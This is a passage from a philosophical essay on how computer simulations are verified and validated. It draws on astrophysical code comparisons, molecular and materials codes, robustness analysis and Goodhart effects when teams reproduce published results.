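### Piecemeal testing in astrophysics

Kadowaki distinguishes and rejects two easily confused claims: that scientists can always verify a simulation separately from validating it, and that they must do so for its results to be trustworthy. Winsberg's arguments mostly concern the first. If the first is false but the second is true, the most complex simulations are unreliable.

Kadowaki compiled the tests reported for six galaxy simulation programs published between 2000 and 2015. These included problems with known solutions. The tests accumulated over the years, whereas under the strict procedure one would expect each program to have passed a comprehensive set before anyone used it. Of 21 tests of ordinary fluid flow, the only one reported for all six programs was the Sod shock tube, in which gas at high pressure bursts into gas at low pressure. Tests of the rolling waves that form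 where two fluids slide past each other were reported only for the three programs published from 2008 onwards, after a comparison of codes had shown that one family of programs handled mixing badly.

Astrophysicists also used physical knowledge to understand numerical errors. They traced part of the mixing problem to an error that acted like surface tension between the two fluids, although the real gases had none. A physicist can predict where such an error will matter, for example when a galaxy loses gas as it moves through its surroundings. A general estimate of rounding or step-size error would help much less. Kadowaki therefore thinks scientists should use physical and numerical reasoning to support each other.

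One objection is that errors may cancel systematically, so that further testing never reveals them. Kadowaki replies that scientists can design new tests to probe a suspected weakness, much as experimenters do when they suspect that an unknown cause is making a false theory look true.

This is a good answer to accidental cancellation. It is less reassuring about tuning, which deliberately makes errors cancel, at least for the data the scientists use. The two teams with rates of 0.906 and 0.995 could find their mistake by changing the step or the speed of the process, but not by running more tests like the one they had tuned their programs to pass. Kadowaki's survey describes how astrophysicists work, so it cannot by itself show that their methods are good enough.

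A match between two programs is one test among many, and it counts for more when the programs were likely to fail differently in the situation tested. Before 2008, two programs from the family that handled mixing badly could have agreed about a galaxy's gas because both suppressed mixing.

### Keeping tested parts fixed

Vitaly Pronskikh, a physicist at the Fermi National Accelerator Laboratory, is more optimistic about testing the program apart from the theory. In *Computer Modeling and Simulation*, Pronskikh (2019) distinguishes models of elementary processes from the larger simulations that scientists build from them. A particle hitting an atomic nucleus is an elementary process, while a beam heating an accelerator component involves many such collisions. Specialists can often check the small model against exact solutions or an independent calculation. The large simulation has no exact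 solution, so scientists must treat it like an experiment and compare it with measurements.

Pronskikh's main rule is that nobody should alter the small model to improve the large simulation's fit. If a simulated component heats up too little, for example, scientists should not adjust the model of the nucleus until the temperature is right, because the program may then fail for other particles, energies or materials. Similarly, they should use data on individual clouds to set up a model of clouds, and use separate data on weather fronts to test a larger simulation that contains that model.

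The rule would have prevented the mistake in the tuning example. If the first team had measured the rate of decline in a separate experiment and found it to be 1, its program would have given 0.328 with steps of 0.2. The team would then have had reason to blame the poor fit on the calculation, because the rate already had independent support. The rule thus makes the Duhem problem easier, though Pronskikh concedes that separation is not always practical and that separately tested parts may not give the best overall fit.

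How often scientists can apply the rule depends on whether their simulations still have separate parts. In *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity* (2018), Lenhard argues that complex simulations tend to lose them for systematic reasons. Scientists tune one part to make up for faults in another, and they add kludges, which are patches that improve the whole program's performance but can't be justified on their own. Eventually, a part that works well in one program may work badly outside it. Lenhard considers these practices unavoidable to some extent, whereas Pronskikh presents them as a habit that scientists could largely give up. Both may be right about different fields, since particle physicists can isolate a single collision more easily than climate scientists can isolate a single cloud.

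Pronskikh also recommends simulating the same system with two or more different models, and treats agreement between them as a sign that the simulation is adequate. On this view, agreement supports more than the code. In one of Pronskikh's examples, two programs for simulating particle beams, MAD and Synergia, rest on completely different high-level assumptions but use the same laws of electromagnetism. If they agree, the result probably does not depend on the assumptions that differ. But their agreement cannot test the laws they share, which physicists trust because of a long history of experiments.

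### Which model the computer solves

Both sides of this debate speak of checking whether a program solves "the model", but it is not always clear what that is. A digital computer cannot follow the equation x′ = −0.9x through every instant. With steps of 0.2, it works with a different rule:

next x = 0.82 × current x

If the conceptual model is the original equation, the program contains a numerical error of 0.036, which is a matter for verification. If the conceptual model is the rule with steps, the program has no such error, and the whole discrepancy with the exact solution comes from the model, which makes it a matter for validation.

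The choice of step size also affects what counts as agreement. Two teams that correctly program the same equation, one with a step of 0.2 and the other with a step of 0.1, get 0.371 and 0.389. If they had agreed on the step beforehand, their results would match, but partly because they had given up a chance to discover the error.

In large simulations, what the computer calculates differs much more from the equations. A program for fluid flow divides space into cells and cannot represent an eddy smaller than a cell, so scientists add approximate rules for the missing eddies. They may also add artificial viscosity, a friction-like term that keeps the calculation from breaking down and need not correspond to any friction in the real fluid. The output depends on the equations, the grid, the extra terms and all their settings. Durán (2020) argues in *What is a Simulation Model?* that philosophers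 should study simulation models in their own right because they differ significantly from other scientific models.

Even the order of additions can affect a simulation's results. Because computers round numbers, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit on an ordinary machine. A parallel computer, which divides work among many processors, may add the same numbers in a different order each time. In a simulation that magnifies small differences, such as one of a car crash, two runs of the same program can produce visibly different results.

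When two teams' simulations agree, the match is evidence about the choices the teams made separately. It cannot reveal a fault in anything they both took from the published description, which may be only an equation or may also include the grid, the step and the artificial terms. What agreement tests therefore depends on how much the description specifies, but in either case it does not test the theory.

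### Anzola's case for a single standard

Most agent-based models are not based on differential equations, so they avoid the errors that come from dividing continuous time and space into steps. Anzola (2023), in *The Theory-Practice Gap in the Evaluation of Agent-Based Social Simulations*, nevertheless argues that social simulation should give up the distinction between verification and validation. Software engineers introduced it in the 1970s, when their main concern was whether programs did what their designers intended. Social scientists adopted it almost unchanged, although they use programs to learn about the world.

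Anzola's main objection is that programmers have to interpret the conceptual model to turn it into code, which requires knowledge of the society as well as of the programming language. Modellers often describe this step as a translation, which a programmer can get right or wrong. But a translation in the strict sense needs fixed rules, like those for turning "All men are mortal" into a formula of logic, and no such rules exist for turning a description of a society into code.

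Even routine checks can involve such judgements. If a modeller runs the program with no agents and it still reports interactions between agents, the code plainly has a bug. But another common check is to run the program with settings for which the correct result is already known. If the output is wrong, the fault may lie in the code, the conceptual model or the data, and the modeller cannot tell which without thinking about the society being modelled.

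Anzola therefore proposes treating purely technical faults as a matter of debugging or instrument calibration, which scientists in other fields do routinely and seldom report. Everything else, including checking the link from concept to program, would count as validation. The proposal applies only to agent-based social simulation, since equation-based simulations face different problems.

The unstated rule for ties in the tag model is a good example of Anzola's point. The rule determines which of two equally successful agents leaves offspring, and whether that is realistic is a question for a biologist, though a programmer might regard the rule as a detail of the code. Edmonds and Hales could not learn from running the program whether the rule belonged to the theory or only to the implementation.

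Anzola's scheme is less radical than it sounds, because modellers would still have to find bugs, and a matching re-implementation would still help them do it. The scheme would improve how they describe a match. If two teams' results match because both read an ambiguous sentence the same way, they could not report a purely technical success and would have to ask whether that reading suits the society they are modelling. But the match would not answer that question, so calling it part of validation could mislead readers into thinking someone had compared the model with the world.

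### Knowledge that is not in the program

In *Programming as Theory Building*, the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) argued that programmers mainly build a "theory" rather than code and documents. By "theory" he meant an understanding of how the program deals with some part of the world. A programmer with this understanding can explain what each part of the program corresponds to in the world, justify why it is as it is, and see how best to change it. Naur took this sense of the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. It differs from a scientific theory of birds or climate, though a scientist who writes a simulation needs both.

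Naur's main evidence was the history of a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a machine. A second group wanted to extend it for a slightly larger language, and had the full code, extensive documentation and advice from the group that wrote it. Even so, several of the second group's major proposals ignored facilities that the documentation discussed at length, and relied on patches that would have ruined the design. The first group spotted these cases at once and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without such help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but haphazard additions had made that structure useless.

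Programmers can often make the same change in several ways that all give correct output. According to Naur, only someone who understands the program can tell which of them fit its design. Comparing outputs cannot show this. Two simulations may therefore agree even though one team understands its program and the other has patched its program until it works. This difference will matter when the teams try to extend the model to a new question.

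Naur called a program dead once the team that understood it had broken up, even if it still ran and gave useful results. He thought it strictly impossible to recover the team's understanding from documents alone, and recommended that new programmers discard the old program text and solve the problem from scratch. A scientist who re-runs an old simulation may reproduce every number without being able to say why the program contains a particular rule. Re-implementation is close to what Naur recommended, since the second team has to build its own understanding. But that understanding will probably differ from the first team's, and matching output does not show that the two teams would explain the result the same way.

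Naur relied on a few cases from industry, and his claim of strict impossibility seems too strong for small simulations. Edmonds and Hales, for example, worked out the tag model's missing rule for ties from the published tables. They could not learn from the tables whether Riolo and colleagues had chosen that rule for a reason.

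## Agreement among many independent codes

Two programs may agree because both contain the same mistake or use the same flawed method. If ten teams use different methods and all get the same result, a shared fault seems much less likely. Many scientists and some philosophers therefore think that agreement among many codes can be evidence for the result itself, and not only for the programs. Astrophysicists cannot experiment on galaxies, so they rely heavily on comparing simulations and have tested this idea unusually thoroughly.

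### Robustness analysis

In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins suggested how scientists could learn from models that all contain false assumptions. They should study the same problem with several models, each simplified in a different way, and look for results that all the models share. Philosophers call such results robust, and the method robustness analysis. Levins summed it up as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Gueguen's *On Robustness in Cosmological Simulations* explains that the aim was to find out whether a result depends on the essentials of a model or on the details of its simplifications.

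The philosophers Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that this works only if scientists know that one model in the set is true, which they rarely do. Anything all the models implied would then also be true. But if every model is false, as Levins's phrase suggests, a shared result may reflect something the models have in common and nothing in nature. Levins replied that the models share a core of plausible assumptions, and that a result which survives changes to everything else must come from the core. Even if the core does produce the result, whether the result holds in the world still depends on the evidence for the core.

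It is also unclear how different the models have to be. In 2018 the philosopher Jonah Schupbach proposed that a new method adds support when it rules out a rival explanation of the results so far. For example, in 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw tiny particles from pollen grains jiggling in water, and one possible explanation was that they were alive. Looking at more kinds of pollen could not exclude this, but Brown ruled it out by finding the same motion in powdered minerals.

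For example, suppose a program that represents gas as particles predicts that a cloud will survive in a strong wind. The prediction may follow from the equations, or it may be caused by the particle method or by a feature of all existing codes, such as too coarse a resolution. Suppose these three explanations have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Another particle code would give the same result with a probability of 0.9 under any of them. A grid code would do so with a probability of 0.9 under the first and third, but only 0.1 if the particle method is the cause.

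| Codes that agree with the first | The equations imply the result | The particle method causes it | A feature of all the codes causes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Ten more particle codes | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| One grid code | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| A very large number of grid codes | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.29 |

Agreement from ten particle codes does not change the probabilities, but agreement from even one grid code raises the first. No number of grid codes can raise it above about 0.71, however, because they all share the feature that may be at fault.

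In "Robust Simulations" (2007), the philosopher Ryan Muldoon argued that robustness analysis, properly understood and applied, answers two complaints about simulations: that they are too complicated to verify, and that nothing shows they are about reality. The example supports his answer to the first complaint, provided that the codes differ in the right ways. Answering the second requires evidence from outside the codes.

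### The blob test

Astrophysicists mainly use two families of methods to simulate gas. Grid codes divide space into cells and calculate how gas flows between them. Smoothed particle hydrodynamics (SPH) codes represent the gas as moving particles and average its properties over each particle's neighbours.

In 2007 Oscar Agertz and colleagues, who included developers of many of the leading codes, compared the two families on a simple problem. They simulated a round cloud of gas in a wind tunnel. The cloud was ten times as dense as the gas around it, and the wind blew at 2.7 times the speed of sound. In theory, the wind should raise waves on the cloud's surface that grow, roll up and tear it apart. This happened in the grid codes, but the standard SPH codes suppressed the waves and kept the cloud's gas from mixing with the wind.

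The disagreement alone could not show which family of codes was wrong. Agertz and colleagues could tell because physicists can estimate how fast such waves grow without running a simulation, and the grid codes fitted the estimate better. They traced the fault to false pressure forces that SPH creates where density changes sharply. These forces open a gap between the cloud and the wind, and the two gases hardly affect each other across it.

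Before this comparison, two SPH codes that both preserved the cloud would have seemed to confirm each other. They could have agreed on this wrong result even if both teams had programmed standard SPH perfectly, with no shared errors like those Knight and Leveson's students made. Developers took the lesson seriously, and from 2008 onwards they began to report tests of such waves for the codes in Kadowaki's survey. *The robustness of cosmological hydrodynamic simulation predictions to changes in numerics* describes a revised SPH method that removes the artificial surface tension and gives results closer to those of grid codes for how a cold cloud breaks up.

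Comparing codes can also make it less likely that a suspect result is an artefact. In *A Comparative Study of the Streaming Instability*, Baronett, Lyra and colleagues (2026) used seven codes to simulate the streaming instability, in which dust drifting through the gas around a young star gathers into dense filaments. This process may start planet formation. Some codes treated the dust as particles and others as a fluid without pressure. In all seven, the dust began to clump, formed filaments and settled into turbulence.

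The codes' numerical results agreed less closely. On a grid of 512 by 512 cells, the particle codes reached higher peak densities than the fluid codes. The differences were much smaller on a grid of 1,024 by 1,024, which suggests that they came largely from the coarse grid. Under Schupbach's account, this agreement between the two types of code is useful support, because it counts against the idea that one way of representing dust creates the filaments. But every code solved the same problem, a two-dimensional patch of the disc with identical dust grains and no vertical pull from the star, so their agreement cannot show how well that patch represents a real disc.

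### Aquila and AGORA

Simulations of whole galaxies are harder to compare. They cannot resolve individual stars, so each team adds approximate rules for how gas cools, when it turns into stars, and how much energy exploding stars and black holes return to it. Astrophysicists call this returned energy feedback.

In the Aquila project, published by Cecilia Scannapieco and colleagues in 2012, teams ran 13 simulations with nine codes. All the simulations started from the same dark matter halo, the invisible clump of matter in which a galaxy forms, but each team kept its own rules. The resulting galaxies differed widely in mass, size and shape, and none was fully consistent with both theory and observation. The participants concluded that simulations of galaxy formation had little predictive power at that point.

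Gueguen (2019) argues in *On Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* that these disappointing results were more informative than they looked. Two of the codes, Gadget-3 and Arepo, calculated the motion of gas differently but used the same rules for star formation and feedback. Neither produced a galaxy with a disc, so the rules were a more likely cause than the method of calculation. Another code, Ramses, produced a more prominent disc when the team delayed star formation. This is evidence that a more prominent disc forms when gas has more time to settle into a rotating structure before it turns into stars.

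The AGORA project, which began in 2012, tried to make sure its codes simulated the same thing. Its teams used the same starting conditions, cooling software and analysis tools. They also adjusted each code's rules for star formation and feedback until the code produced a realistic disc galaxy. In 2016, nine codes simulated an isolated galaxy the size of the Milky Way. The teams reported remarkable agreement, and concluded that the results depended more on the physics they had put in than on the numerical methods.

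AGORA also helped the teams find and fix errors in their programs. Some differences were easier to explain than to resolve. For example, hot bubbles appeared in the particle code Changa but not in Gasoline, another particle code. The teams attributed this to the number of neighbours over which each code averaged the gas, 64 in Changa and 200 in Gasoline. Giving both codes the same number might have made them agree but would not have shown which number was better.

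Agreement on the properties that teams have calibrated also does not guarantee agreement on others. *The AGORA High-resolution Galaxy Simulations Comparison Project. VI* compares the thin gas around galaxies in eight codes that use the same starting conditions and thresholds for star formation but treat feedback differently. The gas's motion, ionisation and distribution of heavy elements all reflected differences between the codes.

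### Robust results that may be artefacts

One of Gueguen's two arguments against relying on robustness in astrophysics is that a robust result may itself be a numerical artefact. Gueguen's examples come from simulations of cold dark matter, the slow-moving dark matter of the standard cosmological model. These simulations predict several thousand small satellites around a galaxy like the Milky Way, whereas Gueguen gives the observed number as 59. Before astronomers can count the discrepancy against the theory, they need to know whether the prediction follows from the theory or is a numerical artefact.

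The simulations represent dark matter with particles far heavier than real ones. When two particles come close, their gravity would fling them apart unrealistically fast, so programmers weaken gravity at short distances, which they call softening. To check that a result doesn't depend on these choices, astrophysicists vary the number of particles, the softening and the time step until they find a range in which the result stays the same. They call this a convergence study, and Gueguen treats it as a form of robustness analysis.

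Frank van den Bosch and Go Ogiya (2018) used a simple case to find out why small halos so often fall apart in simulations. They put one small halo on a circular orbit inside a larger one, at a tenth of the larger halo's radius. With the usual combinations of particle number and softening, the small halo broke up completely after 5 to 8 billion years. Adding particles and reducing the softening in the recommended proportion hardly changed this, so by the usual standard the result had converged. But with far more particles and much less softening, the simulations converged on a different result, in which a large part of the small halo survived for 13 billion years.

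Gueguen concludes that scientists cannot use convergence to decide which of these robust results to believe. This is right if convergence is all they have. But there is usually a mathematical reason to expect a finer calculation to come closer to the model's equations, as shorter steps do in the Euler example. Van den Bosch and Ogiya themselves separated the effects of softening from those of the larger halo's gravity, and concluded that most or all of the break-up of small halos in simulations has numerical causes. This supports the result that these halos survive.

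In Gueguen's other example, the artefact appears to produce the stability. The density of simulated halos rises steeply towards the centre (a cusp), while many small galaxies seem to have a flatter core. Anton Baushev and colleagues (2017) simulated an isolated halo whose particles should each have kept the same energy and angular momentum. These quantities varied because the heavy simulated particles deflected one another in a way that real dark matter would not. The deflections moved some particles inwards and others outwards, and the two streams almost cancelled out, so the halo's density profile hardly changed.

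A second code may not reveal such a fault if both codes share its cause. Baushev and colleagues ran their simulation with Ph4, which adds up the pull between every pair of particles, and Gadget-2, which saves time by treating distant particles as groups. The streams appeared in both. The codes calculated gravity differently, but both used a limited number of heavy particles.

This is strong evidence that a stable cusp does not show that a simulation is working properly, but weaker evidence that the cusp itself is an artefact. Baushev and colleagues started with a halo that already had a cusp and would have kept it under exact physics, so their simulation did not test whether cold dark matter forms cusps. In the thesis, Gueguen says more cautiously that the profile's stability "likely results from numerical artifacts".

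### Different enough and alike enough

Gueguen also argues that an informative code comparison needs codes that differ in many ways, so that they are unlikely to share an artefact. But if the codes differ too much, they may not simulate the same system, and then we learn little from their agreement or disagreement. Aquila's codes included different physics, so the differences between their results were hard to interpret. AGORA solved that problem by making the codes more alike.

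The program that generated AGORA's starting conditions has its own approximations, which could affect every code in the same way. Agreement on the shape of galaxies is also less impressive when each team has tuned its code to produce a realistic disc. Gueguen points out that two of AGORA's codes, Gadget and Ramses, had also taken part in the Aquila project, where neither produced a realistic galaxy.

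The philosopher Chris Smeenk and the astronomer Sarah Gallagher reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Validating the Universe in a Box* (2020). They accept that agreement would be persuasive across an ideal set of codes that included every workable method and every plausible treatment of the uncertain physics. The available codes cover only a small part of that range. Scientists could try to fill the gaps by replacing one part of a code at a time, but the parts of a complex simulation can rarely be separated cleanly, and writing all the missing codes would be impractical.

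They recommend that scientists go back to the reason for wanting agreement, which is to avoid error, then list the errors that might have produced a result and find the best way to exclude each one. For instance, scientists might run the code on a simplified problem with a known solution, but they would then have to argue that the differences between this problem and a real galaxy do not matter for the error in question.

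Gueguen proposes a more specific procedure, the "crucial simulation". Scientists list the physical and numerical causes that might explain a result, design a simplified case that leaves only one physical and one numerical cause, and identify an outcome that only one of the two would produce. Both dark matter studies roughly followed this pattern. Van den Bosch and Ogiya, for example, used a circular orbit and a single small halo to exclude other physical causes of break-up. Gueguen acknowledges that the procedure can mislead if the list of causes is incomplete. Agreement among any number of codes cannot guarantee that the list is complete.

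### Comparing one part of two codes

Helen Meskhidze, a philosopher who worked on a code comparison with astrophysicists, replied that scientists can escape Gueguen's dilemma by asking a narrower question. The comparison concerned self-interacting dark matter, a hypothetical kind whose particles sometimes bounce off one another. These collisions carry heat into the centre of a halo, which makes the centre expand into a flatter core. The cross-section, given in square centimetres per gram (cm²/g), measures how easily the particles collide.

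Meskhidze, Mercado and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Implementations of Self-Interacting Dark Matter in the Gizmo and Arepo Codes*, switched off gas and stars and simulated one isolated halo with the mass of 10 billion suns. In both codes, the chance that two simulated particles collide in a time step has the form:

P = (σ/m) × M × v × g × Δt

Here σ/m is the cross-section per unit mass, M the mass of a simulated particle, v the relative speed of the two particles and Δt the length of the time step. The codes differ in how they calculate g, which depends on how close the particles are. Gizmo smears out both particles and calculates how much they overlap. Arepo smears out one particle over a region containing about 32 neighbours and chooses its collision partner from them.

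The team ran each code for 10 billion simulated years with cross-sections of 1, 5 and 50 cm²/g. At the higher resolution of 5 million particles, the densities mostly agreed to within 30 percent, and the spread of particle speeds to within 5 percent. Changing the cross-section affected the results much more than switching codes did. Meskhidze and colleagues concluded that either code could distinguish the three cross-sections, but advised against using either code to tell 1 from 1.5 cm²/g.

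Meskhidze regards this as eliminative reasoning of the kind Smeenk and Gallagher recommend. The comparison ruled out one source of error for one purpose, namely the choice between these two ways of calculating collisions. Both codes could still share an artefact.

A common artefact is a serious possibility because the codes are related. With gas switched off, Gizmo calculates gravity with a method derived from Gadget-3, a code by the astrophysicist Volker Springel, who also wrote Arepo. A comparison can therefore include fewer independent methods than codes. For instance, *Field-Level Comparison and Robustness Analysis of Cosmological N-body Simulations*, by Bayer, Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues, compares seven codes, including both Gadget and Gizmo.

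### What happened in core collapse

Meskhidze and colleagues tested only the period in which the halo's core expands. If collisions are frequent enough, the core eventually becomes hotter than its surroundings and starts to lose heat. It then shrinks, becomes hotter still and loses heat faster, until it collapses. In *Numerical Challenges in Modeling Gravothermal Collapse in Self-Interacting Dark Matter Halos*, Palubski, Slone and colleagues (2024) simulated this process using three methods of calculating collisions, including those of Gizmo and Arepo. They put all three into Gizmo so that the rest of the program stayed the same.

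In simulations with a million particles, the three methods gave similar results while the core was expanding but diverged later. In one halo, the core collapsed after 416 units of time with Arepo's method, 461 with Gizmo's and 500 with the third, a spread of about 20 percent. One unit is the time collisions take to redistribute heat through the halo. Slight differences in the number of collisions explained only part of the spread.

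All three methods agreed on a result that depended on the size of the time step. When Palubski and colleagues allowed any two particles up to a 2 percent chance of colliding in a single time step, the collapse reversed, and in some runs the density of the core fell by up to a factor of ten. With a limit of 0.2 percent, the reversal did not occur. Someone who had used only the longer time steps could have mistaken the reversal for a robust prediction about dark matter. The 2 percent limit is Arepo's default, and Gizmo's default is higher, at 20 percent.

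Palubski and colleagues recognised the reversal as an artefact because the halo's total energy, which should have stayed constant, changed by about 15 percent. The likely cause was that some particles collided twice in one step. If different processors handled the two collisions, the second calculation used a velocity that was already out of date, which added energy. They estimated the size of the error as:

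relative change in energy ≈ κ × (number of collisions) / (number of particles)

κ is the highest collision probability the program allows in one step. With κ = 0.02, about 10 million collisions and 1 million particles, the formula gives 0.2, roughly the size of the change they observed.

Even with shorter steps, the program's way of adjusting the softening as it ran created artificial heat, which made collapse about 10 percent faster. In the most detailed simulations, the collapse time still varied by around 10 percent.

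These findings do not contradict the conclusion of Meskhidze and colleagues, who limited it to the expanding phase, but they show how little of it carries over to the next phase of the same process. They also support Schupbach's account, because the three methods chose collisions differently but could all let a particle collide twice in one step. Their agreement therefore could not rule out this shared flaw, which turned out to be the cause. A check on the total energy revealed the problem, and it would have worked with a single method.

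### Molecules and crystals

Disagreements in astrophysics often arise because teams choose different rules for processes they cannot resolve. In some other fields, scientists can specify the model completely, which makes agreement easier to interpret, though not always easy to achieve. In 2017 Michael Schappals and colleagues published a test of agreement between codes in molecular dynamics, which uses the forces between molecules to calculate how they move. Five groups used eight codes for 24 simple tasks, calculating the density and energy of four liquids, including propane and butane, at given temperatures and pressures.

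The instructions fixed the forces between the molecules, so every group was meant to solve the same model. The groups worked separately and sent their results to a coordinator, who gave them only qualitative feedback until the end. The groups needed several rounds to remove gross errors. Most of the remaining differences were small enough for practical purposes, but many were larger than the groups' own estimates of statistical error, and a few were unacceptable. Schappals and colleagues compared this with laboratory work, where different groups also make different systematic errors.

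Agreement is much closer in density functional theory, a method for computing the properties of materials from the density of their electrons. Part of the electrons' energy has no known exact formula, so physicists approximate it. In 2016 Kurt Lejaeghere and colleagues compared 15 codes on crystals of 71 elements. All the codes used the same approximation, called PBE, but they handled the electrons near the atomic nucleus in 40 different ways. Recent methods agreed about as closely as high-precision experiments agree with one another, while some older methods agreed less closely.

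Silicon shows that close agreement among codes is little evidence that the PBE approximation is accurate. The atoms in a silicon crystal form a repeating cube. With PBE, recent codes calculate the length of its side as about 5.47 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and their results differ from one another by about 0.01 ångströms or less. The measured length at room temperature is about 5.43 ångströms, so the codes are wrong by about 0.04 ångströms, at least four times the difference between them.

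The pattern is similar for other elements. In a 2014 study, Lejaeghere and colleagues expressed the difference between two sets of predictions as an energy. Two widely used codes differed from a more exact one by averages of 1.9 and 3.3 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom. The typical difference between prediction and experiment was about ten times as large.

Materials scientists use "precision" for how closely codes agree when they use the same approximation, and "accuracy" for how closely their results match experiment. They can measure precision without knowing accuracy. This is harder in astrophysics, where teams often have to choose numerical methods and approximate physics together. High precision also makes inaccuracy easier to explain. When 15 codes all make silicon's cubic unit cell too large by nearly the same amount, a programming error is unlikely, and the cause is probably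 PBE, the approximation they share.

In 2024, Emanuele Bosoni and colleagues published a larger comparison of 960 crystals, covering each of the first 96 elements in four simple crystals and six oxides. They produced reference results with two codes that treat every electron explicitly, then used those results to check and improve nine faster methods. The new crystals exposed the codes to many more kinds of chemical bond. But all the calculations again used PBE, so closer agreement among them would not bring the predicted size of silicon's cube any nearer to the measured one.

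## What happens when agreement becomes the goal

The teams in these code comparisons mostly wanted to know whether their programs agreed. A journal that rewards successful re-implementations, or a developer who trains an AI system to match published results, creates an incentive to produce agreement whether or not the programs are right. By Goodhart's law, a match should then be weaker evidence that a program implements its conceptual model.

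### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimising a proxy for a goal makes the statistical relationship between the two collapse. They call whoever sets the target the regulator. When someone reproduces a simulation, the regulator might be a journal, with a correct program as the goal and a match with the published output as the proxy. The paper distinguishes regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial effects, and each has a counterpart in simulation.

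In the regressional kind, the proxy M is the goal G plus random noise:

M = G + noise

Anyone who selects cases with a high M also selects cases in which the noise was favourable. Suppose that a correct program passes a statistical comparison with the original 95 percent of the time, and a certain faulty program passes 40 percent of the time. In a single comparison, the correct program is about 2.4 times as likely to pass. Now suppose that a team makes up to five comparisons, rerunning both the original and the new program each time, and reports the first pass. The faulty program will pass at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 0.92, and the correct one almost certainly will, so the reported match is little evidence that the program is correct.

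*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that regressional effects do not seem to be what the original law was about. This is fair, because the noise was there before anyone had a target. But Manheim and Garrabrant note that any inexact measure is subject to these effects, and comparisons between programs that use random numbers are always inexact.

Extremal effects occur when a relationship that holds in ordinary cases breaks down at extreme values. A wind gauge, for instance, may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for. When two teams' programs use random numbers, closer agreement between their results is usually a good sign, but if the results match to the last digit, the teams have probably shared code. A journal that always preferred the closest match would therefore favor copied programs over independent ones.

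Causal effects arise when the regulator's intervention changes how the proxy relates to the goal. Some of these interventions are harmless. A journal that requires complete model descriptions makes programs more likely to be correct and more likely to agree. Most of the remaining mismatches may then be due to chance, so a match is weaker evidence of which programs are correct, but the programs have improved. Metric manipulation is worse. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a teacher changes the grades. A modeller does something similar by adjusting a program's settings until its output matches the published figures.

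In the adversarial kind, someone with different goals responds to the regulator's target. In the standard story, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. A researcher who needs a publication and borrows the original code for a supposedly independent re-implementation is doing much the same, because the journal gets matching results even though nobody has checked the program.

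### Cheap routes to a match

Teams can obtain agreement in several ways that make it less informative, and they need not be dishonest to do so.

| Route to a match | What the match still shows | What might expose a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running the original code | The code produces the published figures | A program written only from the description |
| Reading the original code before re-implementing it | The description can be read as the original programmer read it | A programmer who has not seen the code |
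| Adjusting settings until the outputs coincide | Some settings reproduce the published figures | Results that the team did not use when adjusting |
| Choosing lenient measures | The programs agree on those measures | Measures and limits that the team stated in advance |

The third route is often easy, because a team can usually match about as many published numbers as it has free settings. The two teams that tuned their decay rates with different time steps both matched the target of 0.368, but their results differed when the process ran twice as fast. A re-implementer who has to guess a missing setting could therefore use one published result to choose it and keep the others for testing.

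The fourth route is hard to police because a looser standard of comparison is sometimes reasonable. Wilensky and Rand had a reason for discounting the mismatch on cooperation in the ethnocentrism model, but they gave it after seeing the results. A team under pressure to match the original results could find a similar reason to discount a mismatch on almost any measure.

### The dispute over compulsory code disclosure

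Many scientists think journals should require authors to publish their code. In 2012 Darrel Ince, Les Hatton and John Graham-Cumming argued in *Nature* that, with some exceptions, scientists should release the source code behind any result that depends on computation. They thought exact reproduction would always be uncertain, partly because natural language is ambiguous, but that withholding code made failure more likely. David Donoho had argued in 2010 that researchers benefit from preparing their code for others from the start, because they work more carefully and find it easier to build on their earlier results.

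There is good evidence that descriptions alone are often inadequate. *Replicability or reproducibility?* (Miłkowski, Hensel and Hohol, 2018) discusses an attempt by Manninen and colleagues to re-implement four models of calcium activity in astrocytes, a type of brain cell. Three of the papers lacked necessary information, and two contained serious mistakes in their equations. The team reproduced only one model's results from the published material, and needed a later correction to do it.

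Simulations whose agents are run by large language models (LLMs) have the same problem. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *ODD+LLM*, reviewed 28 published examples. In 77 percent of them, a reader could not determine how the program built its prompts and interpreted the replies, and no paper fully specified its main call to the language model. They also rebuilt one such simulation, a game in which agents settle on names, and varied six choices that a re-implementer has to make. All the defensible readings of the paper gave results within statistical noise of their baseline. This is reassuring about the result, but it also means two teams could get matching results without having read the paper the same way.

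Voluntary sharing has worked poorly. From 2011, *Science* required authors to supply data and code on request. Victoria Stodden and colleagues later selected 204 computational papers from the journal, 24 of which already provided links or supplementary files. They requested material for the other 180 and eventually obtained it for 36 percent. They estimated that about a quarter of the results could be reproduced. Miłkowski and colleagues surveyed 242 articles in three computational neuroscience journals and found code for 32 percent.

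Chanda nevertheless opposes compulsory disclosure. The worry is that researchers will compare the published text with the original program instead of writing their own, and that knowing the program will bias the comparison in three ways:

- They may dismiss a statement in the text as background because nothing in the code corresponds to it.
- They may dismiss a rule in the code as an implementation detail because nothing in the text corresponds to it.
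- They may accept the code's reading of an ambiguous sentence without noticing that there are others.

A programmer who re-implements a simulation from the text alone cannot make these mistakes so easily. If the new output differs from the published graphs, the programmer goes back to the text to look for something missed or misread. Chanda regards this feedback as the method's main strength, because people who get no feedback tend to give up.

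But the same feedback can become a Goodhart problem. A programmer who rereads the text until the graphs match may settle on a strained interpretation because it reproduces them, and then has little reason to keep looking for errors. In the market simulation that Ratliff-Crain and colleagues rebuilt, the version that came closest to the published numbers arguably followed the published description less closely than another version did. Chanda's procedure is safer if the programmer keeps the first version and reports every later change, so that readers can see which choices came from the text and which from the graphs.

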